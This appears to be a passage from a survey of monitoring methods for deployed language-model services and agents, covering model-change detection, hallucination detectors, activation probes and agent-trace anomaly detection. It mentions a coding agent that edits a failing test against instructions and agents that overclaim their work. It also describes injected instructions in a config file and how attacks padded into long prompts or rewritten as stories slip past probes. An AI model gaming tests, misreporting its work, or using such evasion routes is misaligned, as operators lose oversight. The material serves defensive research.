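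Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to detect small changes to a model from its output text alone. Their method, B3IT, uses border inputs, which are prompts whose two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature 0, most prompts always give the same first token, so a slight change to the model has no visible effect. With a border input, rounding noise makes the first token alternate between the two candidates, and a slight change to the model can break the tie so that only one of them appears.

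To find border inputs, the tester sends many short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one first token. The tester then samples five of them 50 times each as a baseline. In each later check, the tester samples the same five prompts three times each and averages their total variation distances from the baseline.

Using several prompts reduces false alarms. If two tokens are equally likely, three samples will all show the same token 25% of the time, so a single prompt would often seem to have changed. The chance that this happens for all five prompts at once is 0.25⁵, or about one in 1,000.

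In a laboratory test on altered versions of nine models, B3IT reached an AUROC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. At the same cost, the best other text-only method, a form of model equality testing at temperature 0, reached 0.61. Raising that to 0.88 cost $67 a year.

The researchers found border inputs for 78% of 131 endpoints on live services. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. This rule filters out brief fluctuations but delays every alarm by four days. They found eight changes. Together AI's records confirmed one of them, in which the provider had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one.

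B3IT needs a temperature near 0, which many of the newest models don't allow, and a visible first token, which some services hide along with the rest of the model's reasoning. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that works with ordinary random sampling. Five prompts ask the model to pick from a list of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which items they pick most often, so 50 answers to each prompt give a recognisable distribution, which the tester compares with 1,000 stored answers per prompt from a trusted endpoint.

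The researchers estimated that the 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for each of four models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For those four, the test gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time when the endpoint served either the advertised model or one of 15 substitutes. The researchers set the false alarm rate at 5%, so running the test daily would still produce a false alarm about every 20 days. Substituting a whole model is also a much larger change than the fine-tuning in the B3IT experiments.

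Identifying models is now generally cheap. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that about 326,000 single-token requests to 165 models cost under $35 in total. With the threshold set so that false alarms and misses were equally common, each occurred 7.3% of the time.

### An alarm doesn't identify the cause

A fixed-prompt test shows that the answers have changed, but the operator still has to find out why and whether it matters. Miao and colleagues kept each model the same and changed only its instructions or settings. When they asked DeepSeek Flash for lowercase answers or made similar changes, it failed at least 99% of the tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was more stable, but it still failed up to 31% of the tests after some minor changes, such as adding a neutral instruction or shortening the output limit.

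A correct alarm can have a harmless cause. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests to an endpoint every few hours and adds up the evidence of change over time. In December 2025 it flagged an endpoint run by the company Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, but it didn't show whether the answers had become worse. To find out, the operator has to test their quality, for example with customer questions that have known answers. Since alarms are rare, this test can be much more expensive than one that runs every hour.

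Some changes also take much longer to detect than others. In laboratory tests, Leshin and colleagues detected a new model, new serving software or quantisation in the next round of requests. They needed 18 rounds, or 14,400 requests, to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

### Faults that fixed prompts miss

The tests above are worst at detecting faults that affect only some requests. Suppose 0.8% of requests go to a misconfigured server. A monitor that sends 24 prompts a day has an 82% chance of missing that server on a given day. If one prompt reaches it and the log probabilities in that response are off by 3 on average, the day's averages move by 3/24 = 0.125, far below the floor of 1.0. A service with a million interactions that day would have sent 8,000 of them to the faulty server.

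Sending more requests would help detect a fault that occurs at random, but not one that depends on the prompt's content. The prompt "x" won't trigger a fault that affects only Thai text or programming questions. It also includes no conversation history, retrieved documents or tool results, so the test can't detect that an agent now loses track of its instructions after 50 steps. A test that reads only the first token may also miss a change that makes answers end too early.

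The shop could cover more of its system by sending realistic questions through the whole agent. A daily question about returning opened headphones would test the search over the help pages as well as the model, and might show that a search update had changed which passages the agent reads. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same idea to tool use, comparing how often a model chooses each tool when given the same requests. However, longer and more realistic tests cost more, and their results vary more from run to run.

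A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known or repeated test prompts, send them to the advertised model and send other prompts to a cheaper one, as Cai and colleagues describe. A single-letter prompt sent every hour would be easy to recognise. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) makes test prompts harder to recognise by using natural-looking ones and sending each only once, but the tester needs its own copy of the advertised model to compare the answers with.

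Secure hardware can certify which model produced an answer, even if the provider treats test prompts differently from other prompts. In a trial by Cai and colleagues with 64 simultaneous requests to a small model, it reduced the number of tokens per second by less than 3%. But the provider has to install and offer it, so a customer can't use it to check a provider that doesn't cooperate.

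## Laboratory tests of detectors that score a single answer

Fixed prompts can show that a model has changed, but to know whether the answer a customer has just received is faulty, the operator needs a detector that scores every answer. Researchers test such detectors on answers that people or models have already labelled. In these tests, each type of detector catches some kinds of fault and does little better than guessing on others. The detectors differ mainly in their input, which ranges from a word count to the activations inside the model.

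### Length, repetition and unexpected characters

The detectors that need the least computation count things in the text. To measure repetition, a program can list every run of four consecutive words and calculate what share appeared earlier in the same answer. If the shop's agent repeats a 20-word sentence 20 times, the answer contains 397 runs but only 20 different ones, so 95% are repeats. A correct answer that lists ten products with the same warranty terms would also score high.

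A program can also count letters from alphabets the shop doesn't expect. That would catch an answer that switches to Korean halfway through a sentence, but it would also flag one that correctly repeats a Korean delivery address.

Researchers have given little attention to checks for repetition or unexpected alphabets. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, and none of the detectors looks for either. Before relying on such a check, operators can at least count how often it fires on their own traffic.

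Answer length has been tested more. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) asked two small models factual questions and looked for hallucinations, which are fluent answers that are false or unsupported. Simple measures, such as the average length of several answers to the same question, often did as well as much more elaborate detectors.

The way researchers label answers can also make length look like a better detector of wrong answers than it is. Many use ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, and count anything below 0.3 as wrong. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model gives a correct ten-word sentence that contains "Paris". The answer includes the whole reference, but "Paris" is only a tenth of its words, so it gets a ROUGE score of 0.18 and is labelled wrong only because it is long.

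### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how improbable the model found its own wording. If the model gave the $n$ tokens of an answer the probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_n$, the perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\right)$$

A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1. The idea is that a model assigns lower probabilities, which raise the perplexity, when it is making something up.

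Unusual wording has the same effect, though. In the earlier example, the shop's agent opened with "Yes" 66.5% of the time and "Sure" 9% of the time. If four more tokens follow, each with a probability of 95%, the perplexity is 1.13 after "Yes" and 1.69 after "Sure". Both answers are correct, but a threshold of 1.5 would flag the one that starts with "Sure". The wrong answer about headphones would probably have low perplexity, since the model was copying a help page. Endless repetition often has low perplexity too, because each repeat makes the next one more probable.

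Janiak and colleagues found that perplexity's test results can depend heavily on how answers are labelled correct or incorrect. On one set of questions, its AUROC for a Mistral model was 0.85 with ROUGE labels but only 0.58 with labels from an LLM judge. For a Llama model, the average AUROC over three sets of questions barely changed (0.72 and 0.73).

### Embedding distance and isolation forests

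Embeddings let a detector compare meanings instead of words. The nearest-neighbour method scores a new text by the distance from its embedding to that of, say, the third-closest text in the baseline. A question about smartwatches would score high if the baseline contained nothing similar.

An isolation forest measures how easily random cuts separate a text from the rest. If five answers have lengths of 28, 30, 31, 33 and 600 words, one cut at a random point between 28 and 600 has a 99% chance of isolating the longest answer, while the others usually need more cuts. The forest repeats this many times, using randomly chosen numbers from the embeddings, and gives high scores to texts that need few cuts.

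Xiao and Fan (2025), in *Text-ADBench*, tested these and other methods with 33 kinds of embedding. They used collections of texts already sorted into categories, treating some categories as normal and others as anomalous. Nearest neighbours had an average AUROC of 0.78 across all the collections and embeddings, compared with 0.68 for isolation forests. Neural-network detectors did no better than simpler ones when each used its best embedding.

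The results depended on how the anomalies differed from normal texts. When one type of encyclopedia entry was normal and other types were anomalous, nearest neighbours averaged 0.84 to 0.95. When positive film reviews were normal and negative ones anomalous, nearest neighbours averaged only 0.57, and isolation forests did no better than guessing. An embedding detector might therefore flag the shop's agent for discussing recipes but not for being rude about returns.

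Varied normal traffic may also make detection harder. The nearest-neighbour method averaged 0.59 when posts from 19 newsgroups were treated as normal and "for sale" posts as anomalous. Variety can't be the whole explanation, because the method did no better on research abstracts when psychology was the only normal subject.

Xiao and Fan also showed a small Mistral model 100 normal texts and asked it to score new ones. On film reviews it reached 0.73, compared with 0.55 for nearest neighbours with Mistral embeddings. On encyclopedia entries it did about as well as guessing, while nearest neighbours scored between 0.85 and almost 1.

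Some operators also use embeddings to measure how far an answer is from the documents it should be based on. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, combined such distances with a model that checks whether the documents support each sentence. On outputs from six language models, a threshold that caught about 95% of the faulty answers also flagged 88% of the correct ones, which is only slightly better than flagging 95% of all answers at random.

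In the headphone example, "You have 30 days to return them" and "You have 14 days to return them" are almost the same sentence, so their embeddings are close together. On another set of errors, written by ChatGPT, an LLM judge caught 67% and flagged 7% of the correct answers. To catch the same share of errors, Sinha's detector would have had to flag about 78% of the correct answers.

### Semantic entropy

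Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether the meaning changes. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, designed this method to find confabulations, which are wrong answers that vary at random from one run to the next. It has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
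2. Group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model checks.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the entropy is $-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$.

Suppose a customer asks whether the warranty on a smartwatch covers water damage, and the help pages don't say. Five samples might look like this:

| Sample | Answer | Group |
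|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Yes, water damage is covered." | A |
| 2 | "The warranty covers water damage." | A |
| 3 | "Yes, it covers damage caused by water." | A |
| 4 | "No, water damage isn't covered." | B |
| 5 | "Only if the watch is rated waterproof." | C |

The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the entropy is

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 0.95$$

The entropy would be 0 if all five answers meant the same thing, even in different words, and ln 5 ≈ 1.61 if each meant something different.

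Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers per question. Across 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated without accounting for meaning. For longer texts, they split the answer into separate claims, wrote questions to which each claim was an answer, and sampled new answers to those questions.

Many normal requests would set off this detector. If a customer asks for a gift idea, five good answers may name five different products, which gives the maximum entropy. The grouping can also be too strict. Farquhar and colleagues asked when a television service had launched, and some samples gave the full date while others gave only the year. The method put them in separate groups and wrongly predicted a confabulation.

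Later tests gave lower scores. Janiak and colleagues used ten samples and found average AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.71 for their two models. Li and colleagues used five samples on a wider range of tasks, including summaries, maths and code, and got results from 0.51 to 0.76.

The method also takes a lot of computation. With ten extra samples per question, a service with a million interactions a day would have to generate ten million more answers and then compare their meanings. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reports a statistical estimate that gives the same performance with 41% fewer samples on average. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) instead predicts the entropy from the model's activations for a single answer, or even from its activations before it starts to answer.

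### Errors that repeat

Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model makes every time. The shop's agent would probably say "30 days" in all ten samples, so the entropy would be 0, the same as for a correct answer.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested semantic entropy on trivia and science questions. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between samples and 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors. The low figures follow almost directly from the definition, since self-consistent errors hardly vary, while correct answers sometimes do.

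More worryingly, as models in the same family got larger, inconsistent errors became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. The largest models tested had 70 to 72 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't show whether the pattern holds for today's leading models.

A second model can help detect self-consistent errors. A larger Llama model consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model made them. However, these questions tested what the models had learned in training. A second model that read the same help pages would probably make the same mistake about headphones.

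### LLM judges

An LLM judge reads the answer together with written instructions, and often a reference such as the returns policy, then gives a score or a verdict. Since it can compare "30 days" with "14 days", it can catch errors that embeddings miss, but only if the reference is right. If the shop extended its return period for Christmas and nobody updated the judge's copy of the policy, the judge would flag every correct answer about the extension.

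Janiak and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's verdicts with those of three people on 200 answers. GPT-4o-mini flagged 96% of the answers that the people considered wrong, and they agreed with 74% of its flags. The sample was harder than usual because the researchers deliberately included many answers on which GPT-4o-mini and ROUGE disagreed.

Judge models also give different verdicts on the same input. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the better of two answers to each of 50 prompts, ten times each at temperature 0. It made the same choice all ten times on 40 prompts. On the other ten prompts, about a third of the pairs of runs produced different choices.

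Other judges' consistency varied from task to task. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether agents that had skipped some files admitted it, left it out or claimed to have read everything. It judged each of 774 cases eight times and gave the same verdict every time on 91% of them. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on a set of open-ended conversations gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61% of the time. The judges were different models, which may explain some of the difference, but judges probably give steadier verdicts on a specific factual question than on a general question about quality.

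A verdict that changes between runs may also be a sign of a borderline case. Rao and Callison-Burch ran a low-cost classifier five times on a set of chemistry answers. Its verdict changed only on answers where its average probability was between 40% and 60%. An operator could have a person review such cases instead of relying on one run.

A judge's average scores vary much less than its individual verdicts. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o mini score 200 answers per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide. Judges are therefore better suited to tracking a daily error rate than to deciding whether one customer got a bad answer.

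Running the same judge repeatedly doesn't remove its biases. According to *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge agreed with itself 86% of the time at temperature 1, but different judges agreed with each other only 76% of the time. Some judges also favoured whichever answer came first, and a majority vote over repeated runs kept that preference.

The choice of judge model can change the flag rate. Kramár and colleagues gave three Gemini 2.5 models the same instructions for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Pro flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions, Flash 14.1% and Flash-Lite 25.5%. Pro also missed more attacks of every kind than Flash did, so its lower flag rate was partly due to a higher threshold for flagging. Flash-Lite missed more than half of the attacks hidden in long prompts, despite having the highest flag rate on harmless questions.

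There is less evidence on how much the wording of the instructions matters. *The Coin Flip Judge?* lists it among the changes that effectively create a different judge. Kramár and colleagues tried eight other prompts and found no significant improvement, but a prompt can change the number of flags without making the judge more accurate. For example, "Is anything wrong with this answer?" would probably produce more flags than "Does this answer give a return period that differs from the policy?" After any change to the instructions or the judge model, the operator should measure the flag rate again on the same stored answers, to avoid mistaking a change in the judge for a change in the agent.

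### Probes that read activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads the activations a language model produces as it processes text. In the simplest kind, a linear probe, each token's activations form a list of numbers $x_j$. Training on labelled examples finds a list of weights $w$, and the score for a text of $n$ tokens is the average

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

A probe reads activations the model already computes, so it adds very little computation. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a prompted language model. But if a business rents its model, only the provider can run a probe on it.

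Li and colleagues compared a trained probe called SAPLMA with perplexity and semantic entropy on the same answers. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

| Detector | Questions and answers | Answers from retrieved text | Summaries | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.67–0.76 | 0.62–0.74 | 0.54–0.64 | 0.54–0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59–0.66 | 0.51–0.61 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.57–0.67 |
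| SAPLMA | 0.74–0.81 | 0.70–0.78 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.60–0.73 |

The probe did best, but it had trained on labelled examples from the same datasets, which the other two methods don't need. Several other detectors also used activations but did worse than perplexity. None of the published AUROCs is below 0.5, although many are very close to it. The researchers may have reversed the scores of detectors that did worse than chance, which would make the weakest ones look slightly better than they are.

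Probes tend to do worse on subjects they weren't trained on. Tan and colleagues trained one probe for a Mistral model on trivia questions and another on science questions, then tested both on self-consistent errors in trivia. The probe trained on trivia had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.69 for the one trained on science.

Long inputs can cause a much larger drop. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts, then hid requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts padded with large amounts of code. These probes read users' prompts instead of the model's answers.

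| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe with windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with instructions | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The linear probe failed because it averages token scores over the whole text. Suppose an attack has 20 tokens that each score +5, and every harmless token scores −1. The average is +0.2 in a 100-token prompt, which is above a threshold of 0, but almost exactly −1 in a 900,000-token prompt. An attention probe gives more weight to tokens that seem relevant, but enough harmless tokens can still outweigh the attack.

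The windowed probe computes a weighted average for each run of ten tokens and uses the highest one, so the surrounding code can't dilute the attack. But a long prompt contains hundreds of thousands of such runs, and one of them may look suspicious by chance. Another design, which used only the highest-scoring tokens, caught every long attack but flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. An attention probe trained directly on long prompts missed only 1.3% of the long attacks, but training it cost 22 times as much.

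Even with the length problem fixed, the windowed probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed. It also flagged 11% of harmless conversations about security. For example, a student who asks how a famous data breach worked may activate the same internal features as someone planning a new one.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Unlike a trained probe, mechanistic anomaly detection needs no examples of the fault. It records the model's activations on trusted examples of normal behaviour and flags later cases with unusual activations. In principle, it could catch a model that gives a normal-looking answer for an abnormal reason.

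A common score is the Mahalanobis distance. If $\mu$ is the average of the trusted activations and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which describes how they vary together, the distance of a new case $x$ is

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

Suppose two activations each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. If both are 2, the distance is about 2. If one is 2 and the other is −2, the distance is about 9, although neither value is unusual by itself.

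In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested the method for the research group EleutherAI. They trained two models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. They trained the detectors on easy questions with names of the first kind and tested them on hard questions with new names of both kinds.

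With the Mahalanobis distance, the average AUROC was 0.82 for a Mistral model and 0.74 for a Llama model. The averages were about the same, at 0.83 and 0.75, on questions where the faulty rule happened to give the correct answer and a detector that checks only whether the answer is right could not have told the cases apart.

The scores behind these averages varied widely between tasks. On each of five arithmetic tasks, the best detector scored at least 0.97 for both models. On questions about city populations and the sentiment of texts, the detectors for the Llama model did no better than guessing on average, even though the model had learned to treat the two groups of names differently. An operator couldn't know in advance which detector would be best. Most of the detectors that used activations did well on the same tasks and badly on the same tasks, so running several would add little.

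Hard but normal cases are likely to cause false alarms. In the science questions, the correct answer was nearly always "true" for easy questions and "false" for hard ones. A correct "false" would therefore look unusual compared with the trusted examples, and the average AUROC for the Mistral model was 0.52. The shop could have the same problem if it built its baseline from simple questions about delivery times and then received a complicated but ordinary warranty question.

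### What planted faults can show

Most of these tests use faults that researchers created or selected. The researchers therefore have reliable labels and can change one thing at a time, as Kramár and colleagues did when they hid attacks in longer prompts. A detector that misses obvious planted faults will probably miss subtler real ones.

Success is harder to interpret, because planted faults may be easier to detect than real ones. Sinha made one set of errors by swapping answers between questions. The detector that flagged 88% of correct answers in the six-model collection caught 96% of the swapped answers with no false alarms. The swapped answers averaged 0.49 on its scale and the correct ones 0.11. In the set with errors written by ChatGPT, the wrong answers averaged 0.33 and the correct ones 0.30.

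Planting a fault can also leave an accidental clue that a live fault wouldn't have. In an earlier version of the EleutherAI test, every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous one contained Bob, so a detector could succeed by recognising the name. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, detection became worse on many tasks. Even then, a detector might have responded to the kind of name in the prompt instead of the faulty reasoning.

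A test with planted anomalies also cannot show how many alarms will be real in production, because that depends on how common anomalies are there. In Xiao and Fan's collections, between 12% and 63% of the test texts were anomalous.

An operator can make its tests more realistic by saving all confirmed faults from its own service and running new detectors on them. It should keep the most recent faults out of training to test how well a detector handles problems that weren't in its training data. The collection will still lack faults that nobody noticed.

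## Laboratory tests of detectors that read agent traces

An agent can send a customer a polite, accurate message after refunding the wrong order. A detector that scores only the message would miss the mistake, so researchers have built detectors that read the whole trace. In laboratory tests, these detectors are good at recognising loops and tool errors. They are worse at catching short, tidy traces in which the agent did the wrong thing. They also flag too many normal traces to be useful as alarms where faults are rare.

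### What a trace adds to an answer

A trace shows which tools the agent chose, in what order and with which arguments, and what each tool returned. It also shows how often the agent repeated a call and how many tokens it used. *TrajectoryDB* (2026), which describes a database for agent traces, adds the model's settings, the versions of the tools, and events such as retries and timeouts.

Suppose the shop's agent usually handles a refund in four calls, but one day makes them in a different order:

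| Step | Usual trace | Odd trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `lookup_order` | `lookup_order` |
| 2 | `check_policy` | `issue_refund` |
| 3 | `issue_refund` | `check_policy` |
| 4 | `send_email` | `send_email` |

Only the order of the calls shows the problem in the odd trace. The agent paid the refund before it checked, so the next customer might get a refund that the policy doesn't allow. The agent has permission to make all of these calls, every call succeeds, and the two emails are identical. If the customer was entitled to the refund, the outcome is also the same.

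A step can also be wrong because of something much earlier in the trace. *AgentGuard* (2026), which learns rules from reviewed traces of coding agents, describes an agent told to fix a bug without changing the tests, which then changes the failing test. Coding agents often edit tests, so a detector has to connect this edit with the original instruction.

### Counting steps, loops and errors

The simplest detectors reduce a trace to a few numbers. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) used 16 features, including the number of steps, the number of tools, token counts and total time. The traces came from a stock-market assistant and a research-writing assistant, each made up of several agents. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, correctly classified 98% of the stock-market traces and 95% of the research traces.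 A method trained only on normal traces reached 96% and 90%.

These scores are probably too optimistic, because the features overlap with the labels. The researchers called a trace anomalous if it contained an error, left the path an expert expected, or used any agent or tool more than once. A detector can recognise much of this by counting steps. Under this rule, a trace would be anomalous if the shop's agent looked up two orders for a customer who had asked about two. More than 60% of the traces were anomalous by this definition. The anomalies that XGBoost missed tended to be short traces that took a wrong path without any loop or error, and in the stock-market test the other method missed all of those too.

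*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) used a stricter definition of failure. Its agents served simulated airline and retail customers, and a run succeeded only if it left the database in the right state. In most failures, the agent gave up, often by handing the customer over to a person.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Distance of the model's activations from those in successful runs | 0.79 |
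| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| Loop detector | 0.67 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.64 |
| Distance of the text's embedding from successful runs | 0.55 |
| LLM judge (Mistral-24B) | 0.43 |

The loop detector had few loops to find, since an agent can give up without repeating anything. The judge labelled 99% of runs as failures, and even its underlying probabilities ranked runs no better than guessing. Some successful runs ended with the same polite hand-off as the failed ones.

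Failing runs were longer than other runs for the airline, where transcript length had an AUROC of 0.74, but slightly shorter for the shop, where the AUROC was 0.46. This is another reason to keep a separate baseline for each type of task.

### Learning the normal order of calls

To catch a refund that comes before the policy check, a detector has to know the usual order. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, present a system that learns it from normal traces:

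1. Sort the tools into levels according to how early they appear. Tools that normal traces use in either order go on the same level.
2. Split each trace into chains that run down through the levels. If a clinic's agent analyses a patient's symptoms and then consults orthopaedics and psychiatry, the trace becomes two chains, one for each department.
3. Have a language model summarise when the agent uses each chain. For example, pain in the knee or arm leads to orthopaedics.

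TraceAegis then checks whether each chain in a new trace has occurred before and whether its conditions hold. The early refund would fail the first check. A trace in which the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department would fail the second, even if the calls came in a normal order.

TraceAegis was tested on a simulated clinic and a simulated purchasing department. Half of the planted anomalies had an unfamiliar order of calls, and the other half had a familiar order but inconsistent content. Using DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, TraceAegis caught 96% of the clinic's anomalies, compared with 78% for DeepSeek-V3 alone. The published figures imply that it flagged about 10 of 300 normal traces, or 3.3%.

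Splitting traces into chains turned out to be essential. The researchers measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Without the split, the F1 score fell from 0.97 to 0.76. In one example, the language model merged visits to three hospital departments into a single rule and left out a step for one of them.

TraceAegis also did well when a technology company's staff attacked one of the company's agents. The agent normally tests a suspected security flaw by running code and then writes a report. In one attack, instructions hidden in a configuration file made it write the report first. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 planted changes to the agent's sequence of calls. This measures recall, so it doesn't show how often the company's ordinary work would have set off an alarm.

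Unfamiliar but legitimate sequences are the obvious source of false alarms. Yagubyan's repeated runs showed that healthy agents vary the order of their calls, so the baseline needs many runs of each task. If the shop added a tool for pairing smartwatches, every trace that used it would fail the first check until the operator updated the baseline. TraceAegis never discards a learned relation between tools, so a faulty trace in the baseline could make the same fault look normal from then on.

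### Finding the faulty step

If a detector can identify the step that went wrong, the agent can go back to that point and try again instead of starting over. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to do this. They needed thousands of faulty traces with known errors, so they made them from good ones:

1. Choose a step in a good trace, usually near the middle.
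2. Damage it, for example by changing an argument, adding a pointless loop, or inserting a message that the task is already finished.
3. Have a language model write the rest of the trace as if the agent had carried on.

The resulting collection has 63,484 traces, half of them faulty. TrajAD reached an F1 score of 82%, compared with 70% for the same model without the extra training. It found the exact step and gave a roughly matching description of the error in 54% of cases, while none of the untrained models exceeded 10%. An agent that relied on it would still often go back to the wrong step, and some steps, such as a refund, may be impossible to undo.

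The researchers required a description because models could score about 71.5% on the step number alone, often by guessing. Naagarajan and Streif found a similar problem in their own data. On three sets of failures, a rule that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, more often than any method that read the traces. When an agent simply gave up, the labelling convention counted that point, usually at the end, as the faulty step. In one group of 596 failures, only 11% contained an action that verifiably made success impossible.

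### A model fast enough for live use

An LLM judge may take more than half a second to read a trace, which is a long delay if the agent must wait for the verdict before acting. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) describes a much smaller model that takes 32 milliseconds on a graphics processor. The model reads the embeddings of the steps in order, compresses them into 128 numbers and reconstructs the steps from those numbers. Because it was trained only on good traces, it tends to reconstruct malformed ones badly. It also compares the compressed trace with the task, which helps it catch plans that are sensible but don't fit the task.

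Trajectory Guard had F1 scores of 0.88 and 0.94 on two sets of traces. Four language models used as judges scored between 0.81 and 0.95 on the combined data and took 557 to 892 milliseconds. An isolation forest that used the average embedding of all the steps scored only 0.53, since one odd step has little effect on an average. Trajectory Guard also loses detail in long traces, because 128 numbers can't hold it all. Its F1 score fell from 0.96 for traces of two to five steps to 0.87 for those with more than ten.

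An F1 score also depends on how common faults are, because precision does. The test sets contained similar numbers of faulty and normal traces. On the set where Trajectory Guard scored 0.94, its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 4% of normal traces. If only 1% of traces were faulty, its F1 score would be about 0.32.

Advani also tested the model on two outside collections, where it caught 86% and 92% of the faulty traces. But neither collection contained any normal traces, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

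### Metadata or content

The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) distinguishes between detectors that use signals derived from a trace and detectors that analyse the trace's original content. The distinction matters because content is more sensitive and many operators don't store it. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) measured how much worse detection is without the content.

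The main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker changed tool-call arguments, results, or both. The metadata consisted of the tool's name, the length of its response, and a number that was computed from the arguments but doesn't reveal their meaning. Zavrak used embeddings of the arguments and responses to represent content.

Some detectors were graph networks, which treat each tool call as a point and link it to the next call and to any later call that uses its result. Others used only the average and maximum values of the embeddings, without these links.

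| Detector | Input | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Best graph network | Metadata | 0.640 |
| Best graph network | Content | 0.917 |
| Neural network without links | Content | 0.896 |
| Logistic regression | Content | 0.917 |
| Random forest | Content | 0.974 |
| XGBoost | Content | 0.975 |

Including content affected scores much more than the type of model did. With content, all three graph networks scored at least 0.89, and the two tree-based methods scored higher still, even though they did not use the order of the calls. The attacks mostly changed what the tools received and returned, not which tools were called or in what order. The odd refund trace has ordinary content but an unusual sequence of calls, so a detector that ignores order would probably miss it.

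Reading the content of traces didn't reveal every attack. In one test, a graph network caught 87% of attacks that changed both arguments and results, but only 37% of those that changed arguments alone. Replacing one order number with another, for example, barely changes an embedding.

All the detectors did worse on a second dataset, ATBench, where a random forest had the highest AUROC, at 0.784. Its sessions were shorter, typically two or three tool calls, and its attacks were subtler. RAS-Eval may also have been easier because all its attacks targeted one model, while its normal sessions came from eight. The detectors may have partly learned to recognise that one model's style.

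Metadata is more useful for faults that change the structure of a trace. It was enough to detect most of the loops and errors in the stock-market test, and the number of steps was a better signal than the text in the customer-service test. An operator probably doesn't need to read what customers wrote to find agents that waste money on repeated calls.

To detect altered arguments, though, the operator has to process names, addresses and whatever else passes through the tools. OpenTelemetry's default settings leave this content out, so many operators would have to start collecting it. Naagarajan and Streif, who used only public test data, note that a monitor on real logs would need data-protection measures, including rights for users to see and delete their data. The shop could compute embeddings as calls arrive and then delete the text, but its staff could not then read the calls that set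 off an alarm.

### When the test repeats the training tasks

Researchers usually split agent traces at random into a training set and a test set, which can put the same task in both. If most of the attacked sessions in a dataset are about calendars, a detector could get a high score by learning to flag any session that opens a calendar, without learning anything about attacks.

Zavrak compared random splits with splits that kept each task entirely in one set, using the same graph network both times.

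| Input | Random split | Separate tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
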